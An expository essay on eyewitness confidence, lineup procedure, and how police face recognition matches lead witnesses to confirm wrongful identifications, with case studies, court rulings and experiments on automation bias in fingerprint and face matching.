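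Wells, Olson and Charman expected a delay before the feedback to help as well, since it would give witnesses time to form their own opinions. They showed 253 people a one-minute video of a man dropping a bomb down an air shaft, then a lineup that didn't include him. Some witnesses received feedback immediately and others 48 hours later, but the delay made no difference. This result doesn't fit the explanation well, although witnesses may just not think about their certainty until someone asks them to.

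Witnesses who answered the questions on both days gave very similar answers each time, whether or not they had received feedback, with correlations for confidence between 0.85 and 0.94. A lawyer who finds that a witness has told the same confident story for months has therefore learned little about whether the confidence came from memory or from feedback.

Witnesses can't reliably report whether feedback has influenced them. Most of those in the 1998 experiments denied that it had affected their answers, but it had affected them as much as it affected those who admitted it. In a 2001 experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, which Wixted and Wells describe, lineup administrators were told to follow a script exactly. Witnesses who picked the person the administrator believed to be guilty still became much more confident. Videotapes showed differences in the administrators' nonverbal behaviour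 after the choice, yet every administrator and 95% of the witnesses believed there had been no feedback.

Confidence can also rise without any reaction from the police. Witnesses become surer when they learn that another witness picked the same person, or when they prepare for cross-examination. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid and easier to recall, which makes it seem more true even when it is false.

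### The case for trusting a first answer

American courts had good reason to distrust confident witnesses. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty, and New Jersey's jury instructions call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells argue that courts are right to distrust confidence at trial but wrong to distrust it at the first identification if the police tested the witness properly.

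Part of their argument is that a low correlation between witnesses' confidence and accuracy can hide a useful relationship. Early studies usually found a correlation between 0 and 0.2. A 1995 review by Sporer and colleagues found 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone, which still sounds modest. Suppose half of all witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. These witnesses are perfectly calibrated, yet the correlation is only about 0.22.

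A jury needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty when a witness has picked them with a given level of confidence. Wixted and Wells therefore calculate, separately for each level of confidence:

accuracy = guilty suspects picked ÷ (guilty suspects picked + innocent suspects picked)

Across 15 experiments, witnesses who were 90–100% confident when they identified a suspect were right 97.1% of the time. Those who were 0–20% confident were right 63.7% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, since half of the lineups in most of the experiments contained the culprit. These figures leave out picks of fillers, the known innocents in a lineup, because the police already know those picks are wrong.

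The 97% counts only picks of suspects, so confident witnesses can be wrong more than 3% of the time. In one of the experiments, by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who were 90–100% confident were right about 85% of the time if picking a filler counts as an error. Suppose 15 of 100 such picks are wrong, and the wrong ones all come from six-person lineups without the culprit and are spread evenly over the faces. Only two or three then fall on the innocent suspect, so about 85 of the 87 or 88 suspects picked are guilty, which is 97%. The other 12 or 13 errors fall on fillers instead of the suspect, a protection missing from procedures without fillers, such as showups and most AI review.

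Wixted and Wells call a lineup "pristine" if it meets five conditions. It must contain only one suspect and follow the four recommendations from 1998: fillers who keep the suspect from standing out, a warning that the culprit may be absent, an administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect, and a record of the witness's confidence at the time of the choice.

Thompson first picked Cotton from a set of photographs that all showed suspects, so the set did not meet the one-suspect condition. Wixted and Wells compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answers.

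They also found support in police records. In Houston, witnesses viewed 348 lineups run by officers who didn't know who the suspect was. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup had five fillers. If an innocent suspect is as likely to be mistakenly picked as any one filler, about three of the 72 suspects picked were innocent, and about 96% of the confident suspect identifications were correct. A statistical model gave a similar figure for high confidence and one closer to 50% for low confidence.

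The Houston estimate depends on the lineups being fair. Researchers checked 30 of them by giving 49 people only a description of the suspect and asking them to pick him out. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected from guessing. This suggests that the average lineup was fair, but a few unfair ones could still account for some confident mistakes.

### How often do the conditions hold?

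High confidence is a much weaker sign of accuracy when the lineup is unfair. Wixted and Wells reanalysed the experiment by Colloff and colleagues, in which some suspects had a distinctive feature that nobody else in the lineup had. The most confident witnesses were accurate about 66% of the time with these lineups and about 86% of the time with fair ones. Even 86% is well below 97%, and Wixted and Wells see no obvious reason for the gap.

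A suspect can also closely resemble the culprit because of how the police found him. Michael McAlister, who spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he didn't commit, became a suspect because he looked like a sketch the police had made with the victim's help. A suspect found this way is likely to resemble the witness's memory of the culprit whether or not he is guilty. Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch, so that the suspect doesn't stand out.

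As recently as 2001, no American jurisdiction used double-blind lineups. By 2017 several states required them, but many jurisdictions still hadn't adopted the full set of conditions, and some didn't record confidence at the time of the identification. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) notes that Dutch guidelines advised police against collecting confidence statements.

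Courts may be unable to tell whether the conditions were met. According to the National Academies guide, critics worry that nobody may know exactly what the police did in a given case. An officer might have told the witness on the phone before the lineup, "We got the guy." A video that starts with the lineup would miss that call. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that suggestions like the officer's largely cancel the later warning that the culprit may be absent, and make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2022) therefore caution against relying too much on confident witnesses.

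Researchers also disagree about what happens when the procedure is good but the witness had a poor view. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) describes the findings since 2017 as mixed. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025) is more favourable to Wixted and Wells. In its analysis, poor viewing conditions made confident identifications much rarer but only somewhat less accurate, presumably because witnesses realised their memories were weak. Some people may be worse at realising this. According to the National Academies guide, confident identifications are far more likely to be wrong when the witness scores poorly on a face recognition test.

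Even a perfect procedure can't fix the problem of testing too many innocent suspects. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. In the 15 experiments, a confident pick was about 33 times as likely to fall on a guilty suspect as on an innocent one (97.1 ÷ 2.9). Multiplying the odds of guilt before the lineup by this number gives the odds after it. The corresponding number for the least confident witnesses is about 1.8. If these ratios held everywhere, the results would be:

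| Suspects in lineups who are guilty | Accuracy at 90–100% confidence | Accuracy at 0–20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% (the Houston estimate) | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

These figures are approximate. Wixted and Wells calculate from a single experiment that confident witnesses are about 90% accurate when 35% of suspects are guilty. But if only 10% of suspects are guilty, roughly one in five confident identifications is wrong.

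Some police forces may well be putting many innocent suspects in lineups. Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups in Northern California in which the witness had picked someone. In 40% of them the police had no prior evidence against the suspect, and in another 30% they had very little. This gives little reason to assume that most of the suspects were guilty, though it doesn't show how many were innocent, since a hunch can be right.

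The warning about low confidence is more reliable, because a hesitant identification is risky however well the police run the lineup. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, examined 161 cases in which DNA evidence later exonerated a person whom a witness had confidently misidentified at trial. The Association for Psychological Science's *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* reports that in almost 57% of them, witnesses recalled a problem with their first identification. They had been unsure, had picked someone else or nobody, or had not seen the culprit's face. Courts convicted even though these warnings were available. Because Garrett's cases include only mistakes, they can't show how many correct identifications also began with doubt.

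### The first test changes the memory

Recording a witness's confidence immediately keeps later feedback from affecting the record, but the lineup itself can still alter the witness's memory. John Wixted, Gary Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett therefore argued in 2021 that the police should test a witness's memory of a particular suspect only once. Loftus and Garrett also co-wrote the 2022 paper warning against over-reliance on confident witnesses, so people who disagree about how much to trust high confidence can still agree that the first test matters most.

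According to this argument, asking a witness "Do you see the person who stole the car?" brings the thief's face to mind, and the witness compares each photograph in the lineup with it. That careful comparison leaves a new memory of every face, including the suspect's. If the suspect appears in a second lineup, the witness may think his face is familiar from the crime, the same source memory failure that mugshots can cause. This can happen even if the witness rejected him the first time and the police did everything properly.

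Clarke, in *Ending Eyewitness Memory Contamination*, describes two experiments on earlier exposure to faces. In one, people saw a staged crime and, 90 minutes later, 15 mugshots that didn't include the culprit. Two weeks later they viewed a lineup, also without the culprit. The rate of false identifications was 8% when the lineup contained only new faces and 20% when it included a face from the mugshots.

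In the other experiment, some people looked through 50 mugshots before viewing a lineup that included the culprit. When the lineup also included someone whose mugshot they had wrongly chosen, they picked that person 70% of the time and the culprit 8% of the time. When it instead included someone whose mugshot they had not chosen, they picked that person 28% of the time and the culprit 18% of the time. The gap between 70% and 28% suggests that familiarity is only part of the problem, and that people may also stick with a choice once they have made it.

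In real cases, a second lineup can also hint at whom the police suspect. A 74-year-old woman who had been raped said she was "almost positive" that a photograph of John Jerome White showed her attacker. She picked him again from a live lineup, where he was the only person whose photograph she had already seen. By the trial, she was certain. DNA evidence exonerated White after 22 years and showed that the real attacker had been in the same lineup. The victim may have recognised White from the photograph or inferred from his reappearance that the police suspected him, and neither could have happened if she had been tested only once.

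The rule would also end most courtroom identifications, because a witness who points at the defendant has usually identified him before. Wixted and his co-authors discuss Charles Don Flores, whom a Texas court sentenced to death largely because a witness confidently identified him at trial. She had not identified him in the first lineup she viewed. The researchers argue that this is evidence of innocence, and that the court should have given it more weight than her later certainty.

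The rule's drawback is that the police can't repair a bad first test. If the photograph is poor or the fillers are obviously wrong, a better lineup the next day will still test a memory that the first test changed. This makes it more important to have evidence against a suspect, and to choose good fillers, before showing the witness anything.

### Recording confidence at the first decision

The officer should therefore ask how sure the witness is at the first decision, before anyone reacts to it, and record the answer in the witness's own words, because a paraphrase can remove the doubt. Clarke describes how a remark that one person "looks the most like the culprit" can become a positive identification in the police report. A number is also useful, but it can leave out important information. The victim in Uriah Courtney's case put her confidence at 60%, but her phrase "most similar" also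 suggested that she was comparing the photographs with one another.

Steblay, Wells and Douglass want police to record the witness's other judgements before feedback too, preferably on video, including how well the witness saw the culprit and how much attention they paid, which courts ask about. The same goes for witnesses who pick a filler or nobody, since both responses are evidence that the suspect may be innocent. Wixted and Wells cite reviews of police files in which officers always recorded picks of suspects but left out picks of fillers. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, administrators who didn't know who the suspect was recorded every pick, while those who knew often left out picks of fillers.

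The court should treat a later confidence rating as a separate measurement, not a correction of the first, because it reflects the original memory together with whatever the witness has since seen, heard and rehearsed. In Courtney's case, the victim's certainty at trial was a reason to ask what had happened to her since the 60% rating, not a reason to revise it.

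## What happens when face recognition picks the suspect a witness sees?

Under the 2020 recommendations, police should have evidence against a suspect before they show his face to a witness. When police have only a surveillance picture of a stranger, they can search a database for similar faces and take a suspect from the results. American police have done this since 2001, when the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, set up the first system. A search can produce a name in a case with no leads. But it finds people by their appearance, and the witness then judges them by their appearance too, so one mistake can look like two separate identifications.

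### From a camera to an arrest

The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit brought for a man who says face recognition led to his wrongful arrest, explains how a search works. An officer supplies a probe image, often a still from surveillance video. The software converts the face into a numerical code called a template, compares it with the templates of stored photographs, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The stored photographs are mostly mugshots and driver's licence pictures, taken face-on in good light, while the probe image may be dark, blurred or taken from an angle. The software returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches that can contain dozens or hundreds of faces.

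According to Rouse's *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), police most often use face recognition by having an officer pick one face from the list and put it in a photo lineup with fillers. If the witness picks that face too, the police may make an arrest.

| Step | Who decides | How the decision depends on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the probe image | Officer | It doesn't, but a poor image makes the results less reliable |
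| Choose one candidate | Analyst or detective | The choice is limited to faces the software returned, often with scores beside them |
| Build the lineup | Detective | The suspect comes from the list, and the fillers are chosen to look like him |
| Pick a face | Witness | One face is there because it resembles the culprit |
| Approve the arrest | Judge | The application may present the match and the witness's pick as separate evidence |

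A similarity score of 93% means that two templates are close on the software's own scale. Some systems report similarity as a number out of 1,000 instead. The percentage is easy to misread as a 93% chance that the photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on whether the culprit is in the database and how many other people in it would score as high.

### Why the wrong person looks right

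Suppose a database holds one million photographs, one for each person, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The expected number of innocent people it will match to a probe image is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

The search returns about eleven candidates if the culprit is in the database, including him, and about ten if he isn't. When he isn't, an innocent person almost always ranks first, because the chance that the search returns nobody is about one in 22,000.

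With a stricter setting that allows one false match in ten million comparisons, the same search would produce an innocent match only about one time in ten. But databases grow, and the one in Pinellas County held over 38.5 million images by 2022, enough for about four false matches per search even at the stricter setting. A stricter setting also misses more culprits, especially when the probe image is poor. The error rates used here are invented, and real ones vary with the software, the photographs and the people in them.

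The people on the list are innocent, but the face search chose them because their photographs resemble the culprit's. An innocent man suspected because of a neighbour's tip has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six. When the suspect comes from a face search, the police choose fillers who look like him. Those fillers resemble the culprit only because they look like the suspect, so an innocent suspect is likely to look the most like the culprit of anyone in the lineup.

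The ACLU of Florida argues that when the software picks the wrong man and a witness then identifies him, the witness is repeating the software's error. This argument is based on how the search works rather than on an experiment, and it depends on the same resemblance leading both the software and the witness to him. If the probe image is very blurred, the software might return someone who looks like the blurred image but not much like the culprit, and a witness with a good memory could then reject him.

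Witnesses can confuse two people who look alike. Rouse describes the case of Richard Jones, who was convicted of a robbery in Kansas and spent nearly two decades in prison. Other prisoners kept telling Jones that he looked like a man called Richard Amos, who turned out to have lived at an address connected with the crime. The witness who had identified Jones could not tell the two men apart in side-by-side photographs. A face search looks for people who, like Jones, resemble someone connected with a crime.

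The usual check on a lineup's fairness, which researchers used in Houston, could miss the problem. People given only a description, such as "white man, about fifty, brown hair", would have no reason to pick a lookalike over five fillers with the same features. A witness who remembers the culprit's face would have a reason, so the lineup could pass the check and still lead that witness to pick the wrong man.

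The same problem affects estimates of accuracy from police records, because they assume that a witness is no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one filler. This assumption is reasonable for a suspect found through a tip, but probably too optimistic for one found by a face search. The five conditions for a "pristine" lineup also don't cover how the police found the suspect. An officer could meet all five and still get a confident identification of a lookalike, because the witness would be confident if the face closely matched their memory.

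### Can better fillers fix it?

If police applied Wixted and Wells's advice on sketches to face searches, they would choose lineup fillers who resemble the probe image, so that the suspect isn't the only one who does.

Fillers can resemble the suspect too closely. In 2018 Amanda Bergold and Paul Heaton used face-matching software to choose fillers from databases of 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 photographs. The larger the database, the more closely the fillers resembled the suspect, and the less accurate the witnesses were. They picked the culprit less often when he was present, and picked fillers more often whether he was present or not. In their 2020 review, which Rouse quotes, Wells and his co-authors attribute the loss of correct identifications to "too much similarity between the fillers and the suspect".

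Very similar fillers might still protect an innocent lookalike by drawing mistaken picks away from him, but fewer witnesses would identify guilty suspects. Taking the fillers straight from the candidate list would create another problem, because the police have to know that a filler is innocent. If the detective has chosen the wrong candidate, the real culprit may be further down the list. The police could then put him in the lineup as a filler, and a witness who correctly picked him would be recorded as mistaken.

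### What the witnesses were shown

Police in Detroit ran a face recognition search using a still from a video of a man stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The search led to an old driver's licence photograph of Robert Williams. A detective put the photograph in a six-person lineup and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and the police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about thirty hours.

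The contractor and the software had both compared Williams's photograph with a face in the same video, the contractor from memory. She was therefore not really an eyewitness. Her choice could show that Williams looked like the man in the footage, but the search had already found that.

In St. Louis, two men beat a security guard on a train platform, leaving him with a brain injury. The police ran a face recognition search on an image of an attacker whose face was partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. They then showed the guard a photo lineup that included Christopher Gatlin, although the guard had told them he remembered almost nothing of the attack. He picked Gatlin, and the police arrested Gatlin in August 2021. It took Gatlin more than two years to clear his name. In this case the witness had been at the crime, but he may have had little memory of it left for a lineup to test.

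After a face recognition search in a 2018 shoplifting investigation in the Bronx, the police texted a security guard one mugshot and asked, "Is this the guy?" The guard said it was. The accused man said he had been at a hospital, where his son was about to be born. The text message was a showup with no fillers, and it made clear whom the police suspected. The guard's "yes" therefore added very little to the match, whether or not the alibi was true.

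The Florida lawsuit describes the path from search to arrest in more detail, though it gives only the plaintiff's side. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen with a phone. The lawsuit alleges that the police then used those photographs, or others of no better quality, as probe images. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

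The investigator noted a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. According to the ACLU of Florida, the sergeant who ran the search did not tell the investigator how many other candidates it had returned or what their scores were. The investigator called Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls the investigator replying, "I'm convinced it's you."

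The police showed photographs only to the restaurant's manager, not to the girl. The manager had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said, but she knew him as a regular customer. Ten weeks later, an officer showed her six photographs one at a time, then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

One objection in the lawsuit is that showing all six photographs together encouraged the manager to compare them. This is one of the weaker ones, because the research offers little support for sequential lineups. The better objections are that the police had no evidence against Dillon apart from the search, and that the fillers were chosen to resemble him rather than the man in the footage.

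The manager's identification should also have raised doubts about Dillon's guilt, because she said the culprit was a regular at the McDonald's, and Dillon lived a 600-mile round trip away. The application for an arrest warrant mentioned that she had picked the same man as the face search, but it left out both of these facts. It also left out Dillon's denial and a search of licence plate cameras, which had found neither of his vehicles in the county around that date. The camera search was weak evidence, since he could have avoided the cameras or travelled without either vehicle.

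A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and months facing prosecution before the charges were dropped.

Sometimes a police officer confirms the match by looking at the images, as happened before the wrongful arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey in 2019 and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland in 2022. In such cases, the confirmation doesn't even appear to come from an outside witness.

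### How many wrongful arrests are there?

In June 2026, the ACLU of Florida counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face recognition match. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo lineup. CBS News reported "more than a dozen" such arrests the same month. Only six of the arrests named in the lawsuit had been reported by July 2024, when the police applied for the warrant against Dillon.

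Some of the increase comes from old cases that took years to become public. Police arrested Gatlin in 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, and her case became public in April 2026. There may be many more such cases, because people who don't know about a face recognition search can't report that it went wrong.

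The known cases can't show how often these searches lead to wrongful arrests, because nobody collects national figures on how many arrests follow a search or what share of those arrested are innocent. The cases do show that asking a witness to confirm a match is not a dependable way to catch a false one.

### Witness-washing

Nathan Rouse, who teaches law at New York University, uses the term "witness-washing" for hiding an algorithm's part in a decision behind a human witness. First, an algorithm produces a result that matters to a legal case, then a person makes a decision based on it, and finally the authorities present the decision as entirely human. With face recognition, the jury hears that a witness picked the defendant from a lineup, but not that the defendant was in the lineup because of a face recognition match.

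Rouse's clearest example is the Florida case of Willie Allen Lynch, accused of selling two undercover detectives $50 worth of crack cocaine in 2015. An analyst ran a photograph of the seller through the Pinellas County system and sent the detectives Lynch's picture and criminal history. One detective told the jury that he got Lynch's name "through investigation" and then recognised him in a database.

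The defence knew about the search only because Florida, unusually, lets defendants question witnesses before trial. The analyst said the software rated matches with stars and Lynch's photograph had one, but she didn't know how many were possible. Lynch was convicted, and he maintains the match was false. In 2018 an appeals court rejected his complaint that prosecutors had not disclosed the other faces the search returned, partly because the jurors had themselves compared the seller's photograph with Lynch.

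A Maryland court had gone further in *Geiger v. State* in 2017. It said that the reliability of a face search "does not matter" when the search only guides an investigator and prosecutors don't use it as evidence. On this view, a search is like an anonymous tip. A bad tip can lead to good evidence, and the court needs to examine only that evidence.

Rouse replies that a face search changes what the later evidence means. He compares a lineup to an experiment, as Gary Wells does. If a witness recognises a suspect whom the police found without a face search, the most likely explanation is that the witness has seen that person before. If the police found the suspect by searching for the culprit's face, another possible explanation is that the suspect and the culprit just look alike. Rouse calls the search a confounding variable, a hidden factor that could produce the result by itself. A court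 that doesn't know about the search will give the lineup too much weight.

This seems right, and it is why the comparison with an anonymous tip fails. A tip that someone was near the crime doesn't make an innocent suspect more likely to resemble the culprit. But Rouse probably overstates how new the problem is when he says that, before face recognition, police were extremely unlikely to present an unrelated lookalike. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he resembled a sketch. Police who publish a surveillance picture and ask for names also get the names of people who look like the culprit. Face recognition is new in that it can quickly compare the picture with millions of people, most of whom no neighbour or officer would have thought of.

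The scale of witness-washing is also uncertain, and Rouse acknowledges that nobody can currently determine how many cases are affected. Elsewhere he writes that prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases in this way, an estimate he bases on the number of searches, such as the 22,000 or more that New York police ran between 2016 and 2019. But many searches lead to no suspect, and many suspects never reach a lineup.

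A court assessing the lineup would need at least the probe image, the candidate list with its scores, and an explanation of why the analyst chose this candidate and how the police selected the fillers. The list could also help the defence, since it names other people who look like the culprit. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reversed a decision that had denied the defence information about the search. But the court also said that the reason someone is in a lineup is irrelevant to whether the lineup is suggestive.

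That last statement is defensible if "suggestive" refers only to what the police do in front of the witness. A witness can make an independent judgement if neither they nor the officer running the lineup knows anything about the search. That judgement is still a poor check on the software, because a resemblance that misleads the software can also mislead the witness. The ACLU (2024) argued for a broader reading in a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. It called an identification based solely on a face search "inherently suggestive".

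### The case for treating a match as a lead

Supporters of police face recognition generally defend it as a source of leads, and the arithmetic supports this defense. In the example above, a search reduces a million people to about eleven. A detective could not interview a million people, but could check in a few days where eleven of them were at the time of the crime.

The gain depends on what the detective checks next. Suppose only one innocent person in a hundred could have been at the scene that night. Checking the whereabouts of all eleven candidates would leave only the culprit about nine times in ten. If the culprit wasn't in the database, the same check would usually leave no one, which is the right answer. This works because where someone was that night has little to do with what they look like. A lineup relies on appearance again, so it does much less to separate the culprit from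 his lookalikes.

The lawsuit in the Dillon case lists several checks of this kind. The man in the footage seems to have ordered online or through an app, which could have linked him to a phone number or payment card. Phone location data might have shown whether Dillon was in the city. Because the man in the footage was a regular customer, older footage might have included a better picture of him.

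Supporters accept police use of face recognition on the condition that officers investigate independently before they act on a match. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, a trade publication article, McConvey (2026) blames the Jacksonville arrests on police who treated candidates as grounds for arrest instead of as leads. Many police forces already have such a rule. Under the Jacksonville Beach department's policy, in force since April 2022, results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers must determine identity for themselves.

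The rule did not protect Dillon, and the investigator may not have thought he was breaking it. The policy didn't specify what counts as independent evidence or when a lineup may follow a search. An officer who compares two photographs, or shows one to a witness, could believe he has made his own determination. To be useful, the rule has to require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

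Some critics think better rules won't be enough. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told CBS News that Dillon's arrest showed the technology was "fundamentally dangerous". At least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police from using face recognition, according to the Florida lawsuit. A ban would prevent arrests like Dillon's, but police would also lose the technology's correct leads, and the known wrongful arrests can't show how many correct leads there are.

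### What courts and police forces now require

Detroit adopted stricter rules in June 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a photo lineup. Before they hold a lineup based on a search, they also need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. Indiana has a similar rule against arrests based only on a match and a lineup.

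Detroit's limit on lineups matters even if the arrest rule works perfectly. A lineup changes the witness's memory, so the police can't undo the damage by declining to make an arrest. If they find the real culprit a month later, the witness may already be sure that someone else did it.

An Ohio trial judge held that a match from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, did not give officers probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for a warrant. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that the police had first noticed the suspect, Tolbert, on street cameras and thought his build, hair, clothes and walk resembled the gunman's. The ruling threatened a murder prosecution and was appealed.

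Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled on a similar question on 6 November 2026. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective for relying solely on face recognition. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

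The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't decide who is right, and the detective denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from being sued. That makes the decision a warning to other officers, though it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

Meredith also found "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This finding may be more useful to people in Dillon's position, because it concerns what officers must tell a judge. The part about uncorroborated conclusions leaves open what counts as corroboration. Osorio's lawsuit alleged that the detective had relied on the software alone, so Meredith did not have to decide whether a witness's pick from a lineup would have been enough. If it would, the ruling offers little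 protection to someone like Dillon, whose accusers had both a match and a witness who was completely sure.

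## Does an algorithm's suggestion change how investigators judge evidence?

Under the Jacksonville Beach policy, officers were to determine identity for themselves after a face search. But an officer who sees "93% match" beside a candidate may accept the candidate because of the faces or because of the number. Experiments can separate these two influences because researchers can change the software's output while keeping the evidence the same.

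### Fingerprint lists in a different order

Fingerprint searches also return a candidate list with scores. An examiner then compares every candidate with the mark from the crime scene and decides whether the result is an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent altered lists of candidate prints to 23 qualified examiners, who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates for each mark, for a total of 55,200 comparisons across all examiners. About half of the lists contained the right print, which the researchers put first, near the top, near the bottom or last. They varied the position of the same print from examiner to examiner.

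The examiners failed to identify the right print in 26% of cases whether it came first or last on the list, and its position made no clear difference overall. But they spent longer on it when it came first, and quick comparisons produced more mistakes. A lower position seemed to reduce accuracy mainly when the examiner was quick.

Wrong identifications were rare. There were 49, or 12 excluding lists on which an examiner had marked more than one match, probably by misclicking. The errors clustered in the first two places on the list, sometimes when the right print was further down. Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that rank misled the examiners. But the software ranked candidates by their similarity to the mark, so the resemblance itself could explain some of these errors.

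A second experiment tested this better because the researchers scrambled the order of some lists, so rank no longer reflected similarity. Examiners missed more matching prints on the scrambled lists. Wrong identifications again clustered near the top, and in the 10-candidate lists they were more common when the order was scrambled. There were only 31 wrong identifications, however, and in a third experiment neither order nor position had an overall effect on missed matches. Changing the spread of the scores had no overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. Rank probably influences examiners more than scores do, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

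The database held only about 3,000 people, so it contained few close lookalikes, whereas police databases hold millions of people. Dror and Wertheim point to the Madrid bombing case, in which a search turned up an innocent person's print remarkably similar to the true source's, and examiners wrongly called it a match. They suggest that examiners may need to require more similarity before calling a match when a print comes from a large database search than when it comes from an ordinary suspect.

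They don't conclude that police should hide the ranking. When a search finds the right person, he is usually at the top, so spending more time on the top results may be sensible.

A candidate print can also influence an examiner when it has no rank or score. Before comparing prints, an examiner decides whether the mark is clear enough to use. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to call a mark usable if they saw it beside a non-matching print than if they saw it alone, even when the mark was highly unsuitable.

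### Right and wrong labels on faces

At airport e-gates, software compares a traveller with their passport photograph, and a human operator watches for its mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated this with 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of the same person and 15 of different people. Each pair carried the label "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two of their three experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. Thirty students took part in each experiment.

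One group knew that some labels were wrong and was told to ignore them all. They were still more accurate with right labels than with wrong ones, at 81% versus 72% on pairs showing the same person and 69% versus 61% on pairs showing different people. Another group was told to check each pair carefully before answering. Wrong labels cut their accuracy from 85% to 66% on pairs showing the same person and from 70% to 48% on pairs showing different people.

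For the last group, the researchers built trust by showing no wrong labels until the final third of the task. Wrong labels then lowered accuracy by 25 and 39 percentage points. The 39-point drop, for pairs of different people, is uncertain because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label in that part. Still, this group did significantly worse on wrongly labelled pairs than the students who had tried to ignore the labels.

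One possible explanation is that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should lower sensitivity (d′). Howard and colleagues tested this with their uninformative labels and found little sign of a drop. Volunteers correctly said "same person" for 72% of matching pairs labelled "same" and 66% of those labelled "different". They wrongly said it for 25% of non-matching pairs labelled "same" and 17% of those labelled "different". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label, 1.38 with the "different" label and 1.39 with no label. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss, but the criterion clearly shifted, from 0.27 with "different" to 0.05 with "same".

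The percentages that Fysh and Bindemann report fit the same pattern when converted into d′ and c, with "same person" counted as a yes:

| Experiment | Label | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, ignore the labels | "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.2 | −0.30 |
| | "different" | 72% | 31% | 1.1 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann, check each pair | "same" | 85% | 52% | 1.0 | −0.54 |
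| | "different" | 66% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Howard and colleagues | "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| | "different" | 66% | 17% | 1.4 | 0.27 |

The conversions are rough because they use group averages and the students saw few pairs of different people. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the criterion moved somewhat more than sensitivity (0.22 against 0.14), but in both student experiments the label changed the criterion much more than sensitivity. The criterion differed between the two labels by about 0.26 for students who tried to ignore them and about 0.60 for students who used them as something to check.

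There are limits to what a label can make people accept. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, labels moved the average answer by only 0.39 points on the seven-point scale and had a significant effect on only six of the twelve pairs. The danger is probably greatest when someone is already unsure.

### What a lower criterion costs

Suppose a detective comparing faces without any label says "same person" to 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones. The z-values are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68 and c is 0. A "same" label then lowers the criterion by 0.5, which adds 0.5 to both z-values:

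hits: z = 0.84 + 0.5 = 1.34, or about 91%

false alarms: z = −0.84 + 0.5 = −0.34, or about 37%

The difference between the z-values is still 1.68, so the detective is no better at telling true matches from false ones. They accept 11 more of every 100 true matches and 17 more of every 100 false ones.

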